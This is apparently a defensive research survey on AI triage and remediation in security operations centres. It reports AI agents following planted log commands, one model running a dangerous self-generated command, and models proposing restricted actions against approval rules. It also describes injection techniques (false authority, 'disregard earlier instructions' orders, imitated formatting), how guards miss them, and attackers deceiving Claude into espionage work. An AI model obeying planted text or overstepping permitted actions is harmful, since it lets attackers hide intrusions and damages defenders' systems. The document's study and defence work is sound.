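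An attacker can therefore put a prompt injection in the attack request itself, such as a remark that the activity is an approved test. Delivery is easier than with email because the organisation's own monitoring software carries the text to the model. A firewall may pass the text on even when it blocks the request. In August 2026, researchers from the start-up Tenet showed at the DEF CON hacking conference that an AI agent could follow instructions in the record of a blocked request, as SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* reports. According to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*, the attack worked on agents connected to Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry, which companies use to protect or monitor their software.

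In September 2025, Tenable's *The Trifecta* disclosed a similar flaw in Gemini Cloud Assist, Google's tool for summarising cloud logs. Google has since fixed it. The planted text was in the user agent of a web request, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gemini Trifecta Highlights Dangers of Indirect Prompt Injection*.

A SOC can't simply delete the log fields that might mislead the model, because they may also hold the only evidence of an attack. For example, an attempt to break into a database through a web form may be visible only in the text of the request.

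### Labels, summaries and advice

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, measured how often planted text hides an attack. They generated logs of common attacks, such as password guessing and database break-ins, and added an injection to one attacker-written field in each. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, then labelled each log, summarised it or recommended a response. The injections were of four kinds:

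- a direct order to disregard earlier instructions;
- a false claim of authority, which presents the text as a note from the organisation's own security staff;
- imitated structure, which copies the formatting or conclusions of the triage system;
- an order that looks like encoded data.

With three tasks and four levels of defence, this made 48 combinations, each with 120 malicious logs and 80 harmless ones. An injection succeeded if the model labelled a malicious log harmless, recommended no action, or wrote a summary that left out the attack or presented the planted conclusion as true.

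The orders that looked like encoded data never worked. Direct orders never changed a label and had little effect on the other tasks. These failures suggest that the model would rarely have missed the attacks without the injections, so the higher rates below must come from the injections. The table gives success rates in per cent for the two kinds that worked. The last row averages all four.

| Task and injection | No defence | Marked fields | Marked fields and keyword filter | Marked fields and fixed answers |
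|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label, false authority | 68 | 15 | 22 | 33 |
| Label, imitated structure | 17 | 17 | 22 | 16 |
| Summary, false authority | 49 | 44 | 35 | 24 |
| Summary, imitated structure | 96 | 75 | 27 | 38 |
| Advice, false authority | 34 | 11 | 21 | 20 |
| Advice, imitated structure | 39 | 37 | 8 | 10 |
| Average | 26.6 | 17.3 | 13.2 | 11.8 |

The first defence puts markers around each field and tells the model that the contents are untrusted data. This greatly reduced the effect that false authority had on labels but did little against imitated structure, perhaps because an attacker can imitate the markers too.

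The second adds a filter that replaces likely injection phrases before the model reads the log. It helped most with summaries, but it can miss a calm claim that the security team has approved something, because such a claim may not contain any of those phrases.

The third defence keeps the markers, drops the filter and lets the model choose only from a few set answers. The attacker's words cannot appear in the output, but the model still reads them before choosing, and one of the permitted answers is the one the attacker wants. When the planted text claimed false authority, the model got more labels wrong than with the markers alone. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that a forged claim sways the decision more easily when the model has fewer answers to choose from. They did not test the filter and the fixed answers together, but the two act at different points, so the combination might well do better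 than either alone.

The average success rate fell from 26.6% to 11.8%, but this makes the defences look better than they are, because half of the injections included in the average hardly ever work. An attacker who used the most effective kind of injection for each task would succeed 68% of the time on average with no defence, 26% with the filter and 30% with the fixed answers. The last two figures are too close to show which defence is better.

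Summaries were the weakest task, which is a problem because many analysts trust models to write summaries but reach verdicts themselves. Bad summaries are also hard to detect automatically. When imitated structure succeeded against the undefended model, the summary left the attack out, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. It almost never called the log benign, so a search for the word "benign" would have missed nearly every case.

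A summary of only a few records seems especially easy to distort. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* describes 2,250 runs in which five small open models summarised logs after a search step had picked out the relevant ones. The planted text tried to make the summary direct analysts to the attacker's email address. It succeeded in 16.1% of all runs, but in 60.4% of those where one log in a collection of ten carried the text. With 50 logs, the planted record reached the model every time but never succeeded. In some of the larger collections, the search never retrieved the planted record, so those runs didn't test whether the model would follow it. The results for larger collections offer a SOC little reassurance, because triage usually means looking at a handful of records around one alert.

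Pandey and Bhujang tested one old model on artificial logs, and such results go out of date quickly. They also built a simulated analyst from the success rates in earlier research. It predicted that direct orders would hide 92% of attacks from an undefended classifier, but they hid none from the real model.

### Newer and more specialised models

Newer models still act on planted text that fits the context. Barnes (2026), in *OpenSec*, put four frontier models in charge of 40 simulated incidents each, with injections planted in the evidence. An injection counted as successful if the model acted on a detail that appeared only in the planted text. Obvious injections succeeded 0–7% of the time, and ones written to suit the incident succeeded 15–25% of the time. More complicated ones, such as those in several steps or languages, succeeded less often than the tailored ones, at 0–10%.

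Models can differ widely in how often they follow instructions planted in logs. Shah (2026), in *LogJack*, planted 32 instructions in cloud logs and gave the logs to agents that could run commands. Llama 3.3 70B tried to run the planted command in 86% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 54% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. When the prompt told the agents to report their findings and not fix anything, the rate was below 2% for every model except Llama, which still tried in 30% of trials. Telling a triage agent not to make changes is therefore easy and helps considerably, but it doesn't replace withholding the tools that run commands.

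A model can detect an injection and still respond unsafely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the planted text in 72% of Shah's trials. In 19% of trials, it ran a different dangerous command that it had generated itself, which it never did on harmless logs.

The little evidence available mostly suggests that security-specialised models resist planted instructions less well than general ones. In *CyberLLMInstruct* (2025), fine-tuning on security data made every model tested less secure, and resistance to prompt injection fell most. That training data imitated malicious material, so ordinary security text might do less damage. *Accidental Vulnerability* (2025) found that cybersecurity fine-tuning raised the success rate of harmful prompts by roughly one to five percentage points, but its tests were jailbreak-type, so they are weak evidence about instructions planted in logs. Mayoral-Vilches's general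 model also resisted injections better than its security-specialised version.

The tests that do use logs come from practitioners and are very small. In Wolf Solutions' *The Smarter the Model, the Easier to Fool*, a security researcher gave several models 18 log events, eight of which contained injections. All eight injections fooled the instruction-following version of Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B. Between five and seven fooled the reasoning version, depending on the run and the software. The reasoning version sometimes described the attack correctly but still rated it as routine. False claims of authority fooled nearly every model, specialised or general.

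One comparison in that trial favours specialisation. DeepHat and the general coding model it is built on both identified a real exploit that came with a reassuring note, but only DeepHat rated it critical. Security training may help a model judge the severity of attacks it can already identify, though one example can't establish that.

*I Found a Prompt Injection in My Own IDS Triage Tool*, by aaronphifer1, describes a similar problem in a hobby project that used Foundation-Sec-8B on a home network. The software accepted only answers in a fixed format. Three of four tests went well. In the fourth, the planted text named a verdict and a confidence level, and the model returned both. The answer passed the format check because it was well formed. Markers around the untrusted text didn't help either.

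### Putting a guard in front of the triage model

If the triage model can't protect itself, another model can read the log first. Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, built such a system with NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from Nvidia. The guard has to distinguish a log that describes an attack, which the triage model needs to see, from one that contains instructions. If it finds instructions, it blocks the text and the triage model never receives it. Otherwise, the triage model writes its analysis and the guard checks the reply for personal data and details of the network. (That second check could get in the way, since a triage report usually has to name the machine involved.)

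The team tested the guard on 200 attacks embedded in realistic log records and on 1,000 ordinary log lines. Phi-4, a general model with 14 billion parameters, was used for both the guarding and the analysis. The table also shows two attempts to make the system faster.

| Arrangement | Recall | False-positive rate | Model calls per log | Median delay (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, asked to spot attacks | 25.0% | 0.0% | 1 | 0.31 |
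| Full guard | 94.5% | 0.1% | 3.00 | 14.14 |
| Code filter, then full guard | 95.0% | 0.1% | 2.88 | 14.11 |
| Small model, then full guard if suspicious | 58.0% | 0.0% | 1.15 | 0.18 |

The full guard caught 189 attacks instead of 50 and blocked one harmless line. The median delay was about 46 times as long, because a log that passes needs three model calls in a row, and each takes far longer than the short yes-or-no answer of the model alone. At 14 seconds per alert, the one Apple computer used for the tests could process about 6,100 alerts a day one at a time, so the example SOC with 10,000 alerts would need a second machine or a faster one. Koutidis and colleagues consider the delay acceptable when a person reviews the result anyway, but too long for anything that has to happen immediately, such as approving a login.

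The code filter reverses disguises such as look-alike letters and encoded text, then searches for known signs of an attack. It caught all 50 disguised attacks with no false alarms, but the team had written it to undo exactly those disguises. The filter hardly changed the delay, because ordinary logs still went through the whole guard.

The other attempt put a 3-billion-parameter model first and sent only suspicious logs to the full guard. This cut the median delay to 0.18 seconds but lowered recall to 58%, because the full guard didn't check attacks that the small model had classified as harmless. When the team had the full guard confirm those verdicts too, recall returned to 95%, but each log needed an average of 3.64 model calls, more than with the full guard alone. Koutidis and colleagues think merging the guard's two checks into one call and reusing verdicts for similar logs would be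 a better way to save time, but they haven't tested this.

### Why other guards missed nearly everything

Guards have also performed poorly in other tests on logs. Shah tested Microsoft's Prompt Shield, Google's Model Armor and ProtectAI's classifier on 32 instructions planted in logs. Model Armor detected none, and the other two detected one each. All three detected the same instructions when Shah removed the surrounding log text. Shah attributes this to the timestamps, service names and error messages, which make the instruction look like normal operational text. Amazon's guard did not inspect tool results, so it could not detect instructions in them.

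Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, studied agents that diagnose and repair faults in IT systems. They planted text that offered a plausible but false explanation of a fault and a harmful remedy, without instructing the agent to do anything. Agents running on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 adopted the remedy in 90% of 180 trials. Prompt Shield and Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of these texts, and DataSentinel flagged 15%. None of the ten ordinary prompt injections they tested worked on the agent. The team expects the method to work on AI systems in SOCs too, because those systems read the same kinds of record.

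Part of the gap between these results and the 94.5% may come from the choice of guard. Koutidis and colleagues' guard is a much larger model than ProtectAI's classifier or Prompt Guard 2, and its instructions explain the difference between describing an attack and giving an order.

The attacks were probably easier too. All 200 began as prompts from three jailbreak collections, which mostly ask a model for harmful content. The team put them into log records and disguised 50 of them further. A request for dangerous instructions stands out in a server log much more than a note that a login belongs to an approved test. The result is therefore weak evidence about how the guard handles false authority, which was the most effective way to change labels in Pandey and Bhujang's study. The test was also static. Running the same guard on Shah's 32 instructions would take an afternoon and show how much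 of its success carries over to other attacks.

A flag also means something different in triage than in an email filter, where a false alarm blocks a harmless message. In a log, text addressed to an AI analyst is strong evidence that the sender is malicious, so the software should send a flagged alert directly to a person. If the software dropped the alert instead, an attacker could hide an intrusion by planting text that triggers the flag. When flagged alerts go to a person, a false alarm adds only one review. At the reported false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, a day of 10,000 alerts would bring about ten extra reviews, but the sample is small enough that the true number could be around 50. It could be higher still, because harmless alerts in real use look more like attacks than ordinary log lines do.

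### A closed list of actions

Since some injections will get past any guard, Koutidis and colleagues also limited what the triage model can do when it is fooled. The model can't write commands. An action goes through these steps:

1. The model picks an action from a fixed list and names a target. It can block a network address, stop a process, quarantine or delete a file, disable a user account, or run a script that the organisation has prepared.
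2. The management software rejects any action that isn't on the list.
3. It checks that the target has the right form, for example that a request to block an address contains a valid address.
4. It inserts the target into a command that people wrote in advance for that operating system.
5. Before the command runs, ordinary code checks that it uses only approved programs and contains no characters that could change its meaning.

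Limiting how often the system can act on the same target prevents a burst of alerts from triggering a burst of actions. The organisation can also require a person to approve each action.

This prevents the worst outcome, in which planted text becomes a command the attacker designed. Like CaMeL's protection, it doesn't depend on recognising the injection.

The team tested the system on 54 simulated alerts, and the model proposed 41 actions. For password guessing, all 36 proposals correctly named the attacker's address, including one for an alert containing an injection. For a malicious program, the model chose the right action but took the target from the wrong field, and the form check would have rejected the proposal. For a stolen account, the model four times proposed blocking the attacker's address and never proposed disabling the account. Blocking the address is on the list and does no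 damage, but the attacker could log in again from another address.

Koutidis and colleagues describe both kinds of mistake as contained. That description is fair but limited, because all 41 actions were waiting for human approval and none ran. The exercise also tested ordinary errors much more than injections.

The checks test whether the model's output is well formed, not whether it is correct. The address of the company's own mail server is valid, so an attacker who persuades the model to block it gets past every step except human approval. A list of machines that the system must never touch would remove much of this risk. Limiting the model to a few actions still leaves room for error. In Barnes's simulation, the models could only isolate a machine, block a domain or reset a user, yet they took at least one wrong action in 45% to 82.5% of incidents, depending on the model.

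A closed list of permitted answers also doesn't prevent the most common aim of an injection planted in logs, which is to make the model do nothing, because closing an alert is always permitted. The list protects the network from harmful actions by the triage model, but the SOC can still miss an attack.

### Taking the attacker's words out

Pasquini and colleagues propose removing the attacker's text before the model reads the log. During set-up, the defender sends a unique marker through every public input and notes where it appears in the logs. A language model then writes a template for each of those log entries, and people should check the templates. Afterwards, the software replaces each value written by an outsider with a label, such as "username 12", always using the same label for the same value.

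This defence stopped every attack in the tests. The agent repaired faults about as well as before, succeeding in 17 of 36 runs instead of 18. The defence depends on finding every field that an outsider can write to, but defenders have an advantage because they can inspect the software from the inside.

Replacing what visitors type with labels would remove more useful evidence in a SOC. That text rarely helps to explain why a server crashed, but it may be the only trace of an attack on a web form. Labels would preserve some evidence. If somebody tries 300 passwords on one account, they still show 300 failures for the same username. Where labels would hide the evidence, ordinary detection rules can examine the original text and pass on only their result, such as "matches a known database attack". These rules can miss attacks, but they don't follow instructions planted in the text.

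A SOC could also run the triage model twice, once on the full record and once with the labels, and close an alert only if both runs classify it as harmless. Planted text could still raise suspicion, but it couldn't lower suspicion in the second run. An attack that only the full text reveals could still be missed, and the number of model calls would double. None of these studies tested this, though it seems well worth trying.

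Pandey and Bhujang recommend a simpler measure, which is to have the model cite the fields it relied on whenever it judges an alert harmless. Ordinary code could then check who was able to write those fields. A claim in the user agent, which the sender can set, would not justify closing an alert, but an entry in the organisation's own maintenance calendar might. They also want a person to make the final decision on severe alerts, much as Canale's simulation sent high-risk accounts to people whatever the model decided.

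An intrusion that sets off several alerts also helps the defender, because the attacker has to suppress them all. If planted text hides each one with probability *s* and the outcomes are independent, the chance of hiding all *n* is

*s*ⁿ.

False authority succeeded 33% of the time against fixed answers, so if each attempt were independent, hiding all five of five alerts would work only 0.4% of the time. The attempts won't be independent, because the attacker can put the same successful text in every request. But some alerts come from records that an outsider can't write, such as the operating system's list of running programs, and these can still reveal the intruder. That advantage shrinks once the intruder controls a machine and can alter its records too.

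## Writing remediation advice and getting it carried out

Once the SOC confirms an alert, somebody has to contain the attack and then fix the weakness that let it in. Models can help produce three kinds of output at this stage, and each needs a different check.

| Product | What the model receives | What it returns | How a team can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment step | Alerts, logs, the machines and accounts involved, the available actions | One action or a short plan, such as isolating a laptop and resetting a password | Code compares the plan with the organisation's rules, and a person judges whether it fits the incident |
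| Configuration advice | Current settings, software versions, the standard to meet | A change to a setting | The team tries the change on a few machines and confirms that it took effect |
| Code patch | Source code, a description of the flaw, usually an input that triggers it | An edit to the code | The team rebuilds the program, repeats the trigger, runs the tests and reads the edit |

Responders have to contain an intrusion within minutes, often on incomplete evidence, and a mistake can immediately halt a business's operations. Patching is less urgent, but a faulty patch may go unnoticed for years.

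### Whether incident plans follow the rules

Restoring a machine from a backup can destroy the traces an intruder left, so responders should save the evidence first. Isolating a machine that customers depend on usually needs a manager's approval. *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models follow such rules. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 to plan a response to each of 200 closed incidents from a financial-sector SOC.

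The models could choose from five actions. Collecting evidence, resetting administrators' passwords and blocking an outside address needed no approval, but isolating or restoring a machine did. The prompt always marked which actions needed approval, and in half the runs it also spelled out the rules. Ordinary code then checked each plan.

Without the written rules, 36% of Claude's plans and 54% of GPT's broke at least one of them. With the rules, GPT's rate fell to 47%, while Claude's rose to 87%. The study doesn't establish why, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a model will follow a policy just because the policy is in its prompt.

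The analysts who had handled the incidents broke no rules, but that comparison is unfair to the models. Barbieri and colleagues had no approval logs, so they treated the analysts' isolations as approved. The checking code removed 431 restorations and 35 isolations from the models' plans, exactly the numbers that the models had proposed and the analysts had not carried out. A "violation" therefore seems to mean proposing a restricted action that the analysts didn't take, so the analysts could not have committed one. This definition also explains why removing these actions never deleted a step that the analysts had taken.

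The models also had to answer with a plain list of actions, which seems to have left them no way to write "restore this machine once the manager agrees". As an alternative, the team had the code keep restricted actions and send them to a person for approval. This gave analysts more proposals to review, but it is closer to how a SOC would want to work.

More worryingly, in 515 of 800 plans the model omitted a step the analysts had taken, which was to reset administrators' passwords. An intruder who has one of those passwords can log in again. Koutidis and colleagues' triage model left a similar gap when it blocked an attacker's address without disabling the stolen account.

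A fixed list of actions prevents invented steps, and none of the 800 plans contained an action outside the list. But the checking code can't detect a missing step unless a rule requires it. The study had one such rule, for a particular sign that an attacker controls a machine remotely, and none of the 200 incidents triggered it. A SOC that adopts this design should write more rules requiring specific steps, such as a password reset whenever the logs show a stolen account.

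### Recommending a single action

Microsoft's Guided Response, sold as part of its Copilot assistant, makes narrower recommendations. Freitas and Gharib (2024) explain in *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* that these come from a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, rather than a language model. Guided Response is a useful benchmark for language models because it is cheap to run and already serves thousands of customers.

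The system learns from 180 days of alerts and how customers' analysts responded to them. For a new alert, it can recommend containing a user's account, isolating a machine or stopping a virtual machine. It recommends an action only when its confidence passes a threshold set for 90% precision. Freitas and Gharib report that 99% of its recommendations were correct and that it covered 62% of cases.

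The 99% is less impressive than it sounds because Microsoft trained and tested the system only on alerts where an analyst had taken one of the three actions. Analysts take no action on most alerts. The figure shows that the system can predict which action an analyst will choose, given that the analyst acts, but it is little evidence that the system can recognise when to leave a machine alone, which is where the serious mistakes happen. Freitas and Gharib themselves attribute the high score to the relative simplicity of the task.

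They also argue that a wrong action could disable a critical system, so full automation needs very high confidence, such as 99%, which often makes it impractical. A single threshold is too crude, though, because mistakes do much more harm on some machines than on others.

### Judging a written report

Many incidents end with a report that tells other people what to do, and a rule checker can't judge prose. In *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026) tried to define a good report. They drew candidate criteria from 13 public guidelines and interviewed 15 practitioners from eight organisations. No new themes came up after the fourteenth interview.

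Besides accuracy, the practitioners wanted a clear conclusion, next steps in order of priority, the effect on customers or the business, and a level of detail that suited the reader. They also looked for local context, such as what a machine is used for. A report that correctly recommends disconnecting a computer is still poor advice if it doesn't mention that the computer controls a production line.

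Okada and colleagues turned these criteria into a checklist and built MESSALA, a system in which a language model uses the checklist to score reports and suggest improvements. They found that MESSALA's scores matched the judgement of veteran practitioners better than the scores from two general methods did, and that its comments were more specific.

Such a system can catch vague or missing advice before a report goes out. It is less suited to catching invented facts, because a false statement about a server can be clear, concrete and well prioritised. Somebody has to compare the report with the logs to find these errors, and software can check that every machine, account and command in the report exists.

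### Configuration advice

Researchers have studied configuration advice less than plans or patches. It falls between the two, because a configuration change is usually easy to make and reverse but can affect thousands of machines.

A model may recommend a setting that exists only in another version of the software, in which case the change fails visibly or, worse, silently has no effect. It may also give generally correct advice that is wrong for a particular organisation, because nobody has included the relevant local details in its input. For example, turning off an old login method is a standard recommendation, but if the office scanners still depend on it, they will stop sending documents.

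Reading the settings isn't always enough to show that a protection works. *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (Ticong, 2026) reports that some of the issues Claude found, across 25 projects, were protections that had been silently disabled. A team should therefore test the running system after a change. If the advice was to refuse unencrypted connections, the team should attempt one and check that it fails.

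### Why a patch can pass its tests and still be wrong

A typical patching task starts with an input that makes a program crash. The model edits the code, and if the program no longer crashes and its existing tests still pass, the patch looks finished.

Take a program that reserves 64 bytes of memory for a username but never checks the length. The reported input is a name of 80 bytes, which overwrites neighbouring memory. There are at least three ways to get the repair wrong:

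- The patch rejects names of 80 bytes or more. The reported crash disappears, but a name of 70 bytes still overflows.
- The patch rejects names longer than 20 bytes. This closes the flaw but locks out every customer with a longer name, and the tests don't notice because all their names are short.
- The patch corrects the login page, but the password-reset page contains a copy of the same faulty code.

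How much a passed test is worth depends on how often wrong patches pass. If a share *c* of a model's patches are correct and the tests accept all of those along with a share *t* of the wrong ones, the share of accepted patches that are correct is

*c* / (*c* + (1 − *c*)*t*).

If a model's patches are right 60% of the time, and the tests accept all of the right ones and half of the wrong ones, 75% of the accepted patches will be right. If better tests accept only one wrong patch in ten, that share rises to 94% without any improvement in the model.

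AutoPatchBench, which Meta released in April 2025, uses stricter tests for this reason. It contains 136 flaws in real C and C++ programs, all found by fuzzing, which means feeding a program altered inputs until it crashes. A patch must compile and stop the original crash. The benchmark then fuzzes the patched program, which would catch the 70-byte name. It also compares the program's behaviour with that of a version repaired by people, which could catch the locked-out customers. This comparison may reject a valid repair that works differently from the human one, and developers can't use it on a new flaw because it requires a known correct repair.

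The AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA, tested systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. Team Atlanta won the final in August 2025, in which the seven teams' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and patched 43 of them. The systems also found 18 real flaws and patched 11. The average cost was about $152 per task. The contest showed that automatic repair was feasible and cheap, but its results are now mainly of historical interest.

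General models, including cheap ones, have since become good at finding and patching bugs, as Vals AI's test showed. Anthropic has also begun sending suggested fixes to open-source maintainers. *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (Gooding, 2026) describes a free scanner that attaches a proposed fix to each report. Maintainers still have to decide whether each fix is right, and a backlog of these reviews is now building up.

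### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

The security firm VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Loupia's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026). The firm says researchers found most of them with the help of AI. Models' scores on CyberGym, a test of finding vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

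Large companies also struggle to fix weaknesses fast enough. ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026) describes this problem at Microsoft, where dozens of engineers and managers met in May to discuss weaknesses that Anthropic's Mythos model had found in the company's code.

Anthropic's public record of the flaws its models find in open-source software gives the clearest view of the backlog. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck reviewed the record in November and found 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Anthropic had not replied to the magazine's request for comment by publication.

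Anthropic's own dashboard shows a higher count, with 629 flaws patched as of the same date (Anthropic, 2026). KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the two counts use different definitions. VulnCheck counted the flaws labelled "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, whereas the dashboard counts every reported flaw that maintainers have since patched, whether or not they answered the report.

| | VulnCheck, from the ledger | Anthropic's dashboard |
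|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, including those since fixed | 5,083 | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 217 | 629 |
| Share fixed | 4% | 12% |
| Fixed since the September count | 15 | 208 |

The last row uses the September figures from Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). The dashboard's count contradicts VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which presents the 15 fixes as evidence that repair had almost stopped. VulnCheck has some interest in a dramatic story because it sells vulnerability data, though Anthropic has at least as much interest in a flattering one.

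The backlog is also growing by Anthropic's figures. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that the company had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May, of which 97 had patches. By 2 November, the patched share had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of unpatched flaws had tripled from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Over those months, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if the reports stopped.

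In an earlier update on the project, Anthropic said the bottleneck was the human capacity to check and report flaws, and to design and install patches. By October it had identified more than 29,000 possible flaws and reviewed only about 6,000 by hand.

Some of that checking has now moved to maintainers. Outside security firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went to maintainers without such a review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports. Of the 34 that VulnCheck counted, 19 described no vulnerability, six described minor ones and nine awaited a decision. Results from one project aren't enough to estimate an error rate for all the unreviewed reports, and curl may have few serious flaws left to find. But maintainers still have to spend time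 reading a report to find out that it is wrong.

Anthropic also reported some flaws more than once. Its *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a repeat of another of the company's own findings. This weakens VulnCheck's argument that the jump in duplicates, from two to about 1,670, was a sign that other people were finding the same flaws first, but the extra reports are still a nuisance.

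Checking findings more carefully before reporting them seems to help. KIberblick runs a much smaller search for flaws and sends maintainers only findings it has confirmed and can reproduce. By its own count, maintainers have fixed the flaws in 80% of its 120 reports. Those reports cover just 15 projects, so the figure shows what is possible on a small scale.

From 2027, Anthropic will give maintainers 30 days before it publishes details of a serious flaw and 45 days for any other, down from 90, according to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). Zorz's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) attributes the change to AI making it more likely that somebody else will find the same flaw. That is a fair argument for speed, but a shorter deadline doesn't provide more people to write and review patches.

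Attackers will never exploit most of these flaws. Loupia reports that they exploit about 1.4% of recorded vulnerabilities, which would be roughly 1,400 of this year's. AI-found flaws don't seem more dangerous than others. *Les failles de sécurité détectées par l'IA ne s'avèrent pas plus faciles* reports that VulnCheck found attackers had exploited 1.3% of them. VulnCheck also found attacks on only two of 442 flaws credited to Anthropic. Many of these flaws are recent, so the numbers may rise.

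Nobody knows in advance which 1.4% it will be, so a model may be more useful for sorting the backlog than for adding to it. Severity scores alone are a poor guide. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) recommends also considering whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can reach the affected system and what the business would lose. A model can gather much of this from an accurate inventory of the organisation's machines.

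A published patch protects nobody until the organisations that run the software install it. The advice therefore needs a named owner and a deadline, and the team should close the task only after a new scan shows that the flaw is gone.

### The cost of a wrong containment step

An online shop's order database starts sending several gigabytes to an unfamiliar address at two in the afternoon. The triage model classifies the transfer as theft of customer records, and the software isolates the server. The database team had started a backup to a new provider that morning. Finding the cause and reconnecting the server takes two hours, and the shop takes $20,000 in orders an hour, so the mistake costs up to $40,000. A call to the database team would have settled the question in 15 minutes.

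But those 15 minutes would be expensive in a real theft. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real, *C* the cost of isolating a machine by mistake and *D* the extra damage an attacker does while the software waits for a person. Acting at once is better on average if

*pD* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*C* + *D*).

If the delay would cost $100,000 in a real attack, the software should ask before isolating the order server unless *p* is above 29%. For an ordinary laptop, a mistake might cost $100 in lost work and a delay $5,000, so the threshold is 2%. The same alert can therefore justify isolating a laptop automatically but phoning someone before isolating the order server.

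The formula assumes that a person answers promptly and spots the mistake. If nobody is on duty at three in the morning, the delay might last hours and *D* would be much larger. It might then be right to isolate even the order server automatically, particularly as few customers would be shopping. The probability also has to come from test results, not the model's stated confidence.

High precision doesn't remove the problem. If software isolates 300 machines a month and is right 99% of the time, it still isolates three by mistake every month. Those three mistakes would cost about $300 in total if the machines were laptops, but $120,000 if they were servers like this one.

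### What can run without approval

The best actions to automate are those that do little harm when wrong and are easy to undo. The list below is a reasonable starting point for most organisations, although each should adjust it to its own systems.

| Action | Approval | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Save logs and copies of evidence | Not needed | Store them where the intruder can't alter them |
| Quarantine an email | Not needed | Keep it so that a person can release it |
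| Block an outside address | Usually not needed | Exempt suppliers and shared services, and let the block expire |
| Isolate an ordinary laptop | Not needed if the evidence is strong | Tell the user whom to call |
| Isolate a server or disable an administrator's account | Needed | Agree exceptions in advance for hours when nobody is on duty |
| Restore a machine or delete files | Needed | Save the evidence first |
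| Change a setting on many machines | Needed | Start with a small group and prepare a way back |
| Install a supplier's patch | Needed for critical systems | Try it on a test group first |
| Add a patch written by a model | Needed | A developer who knows the code reads it |

The rules in Barbieri and colleagues' study let responders reset administrators' passwords without approval. That suits an emergency, but software that logs in with the same password may stop working when it changes. An organisation should know which accounts its software uses before it lets a model reset their passwords.

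Software outside the model should enforce these conditions, because planted text can manipulate the model's advice. The person who approves a step needs the evidence, the name and role of the machine, and a way to reverse the action. If the request is only "isolate server 14", the approver can't tell that the machine takes customer orders.

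## Whether defenders keep pace in practice

Most results so far come from benchmarks, recorded alerts and simulated networks. In a live intrusion, defenders also have to act before the attacker finishes.

Let *d* be the time from an intruder's entry to the first useful alert, *r* the time from that alert until somebody contains the intruder, and *a* the time the intruder needs to do serious damage. The defenders are fast enough if

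*d* + *r* < *a*.

Suppose an intruder needs 12 hours to finish an attack. If a triage model raises an alert within ten minutes on Friday night but no analyst reads it until Monday, the fast alert doesn't help. A better model shortens the detection time *d*, but the response time *r* depends mostly on staffing and on what the software is allowed to do without an analyst.

A few fast responses wouldn't show that defenders keep pace in general. Showing that would also require counting the attacks they stop, including those that get no news coverage, and comparing costs. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker who keeps trying spends *c*/*p* per success on average. A defence that stops only some attacks can therefore be worth having if it makes success expensive enough.

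### Espionage and theft

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. It attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work. The attackers told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms, and they divided the attack into tasks that each looked harmless.

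In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding a flaw, exploiting it and exploring the network behind it, while a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the work. Claude spent another 2 to 6 hours taking the contents of a database, which required 5 to 20 minutes from a person.

Anthropic, which supplied the attackers' model, eventually noticed the campaign because of the sustained activity, and it doesn't credit any of the targets with detecting it. Over the next ten days, Anthropic worked out the extent of the campaign and banned accounts as it found them. Its investigators used Claude heavily to analyse the data, but Anthropic doesn't say whether a model also raised the first alarm or how long the attackers had been active by then.

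Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions, but the other targets' defences may not be why the rest failed. Some attacks may have failed because Claude made things up, including login details that didn't work, and others because Anthropic closed the attackers' accounts first.

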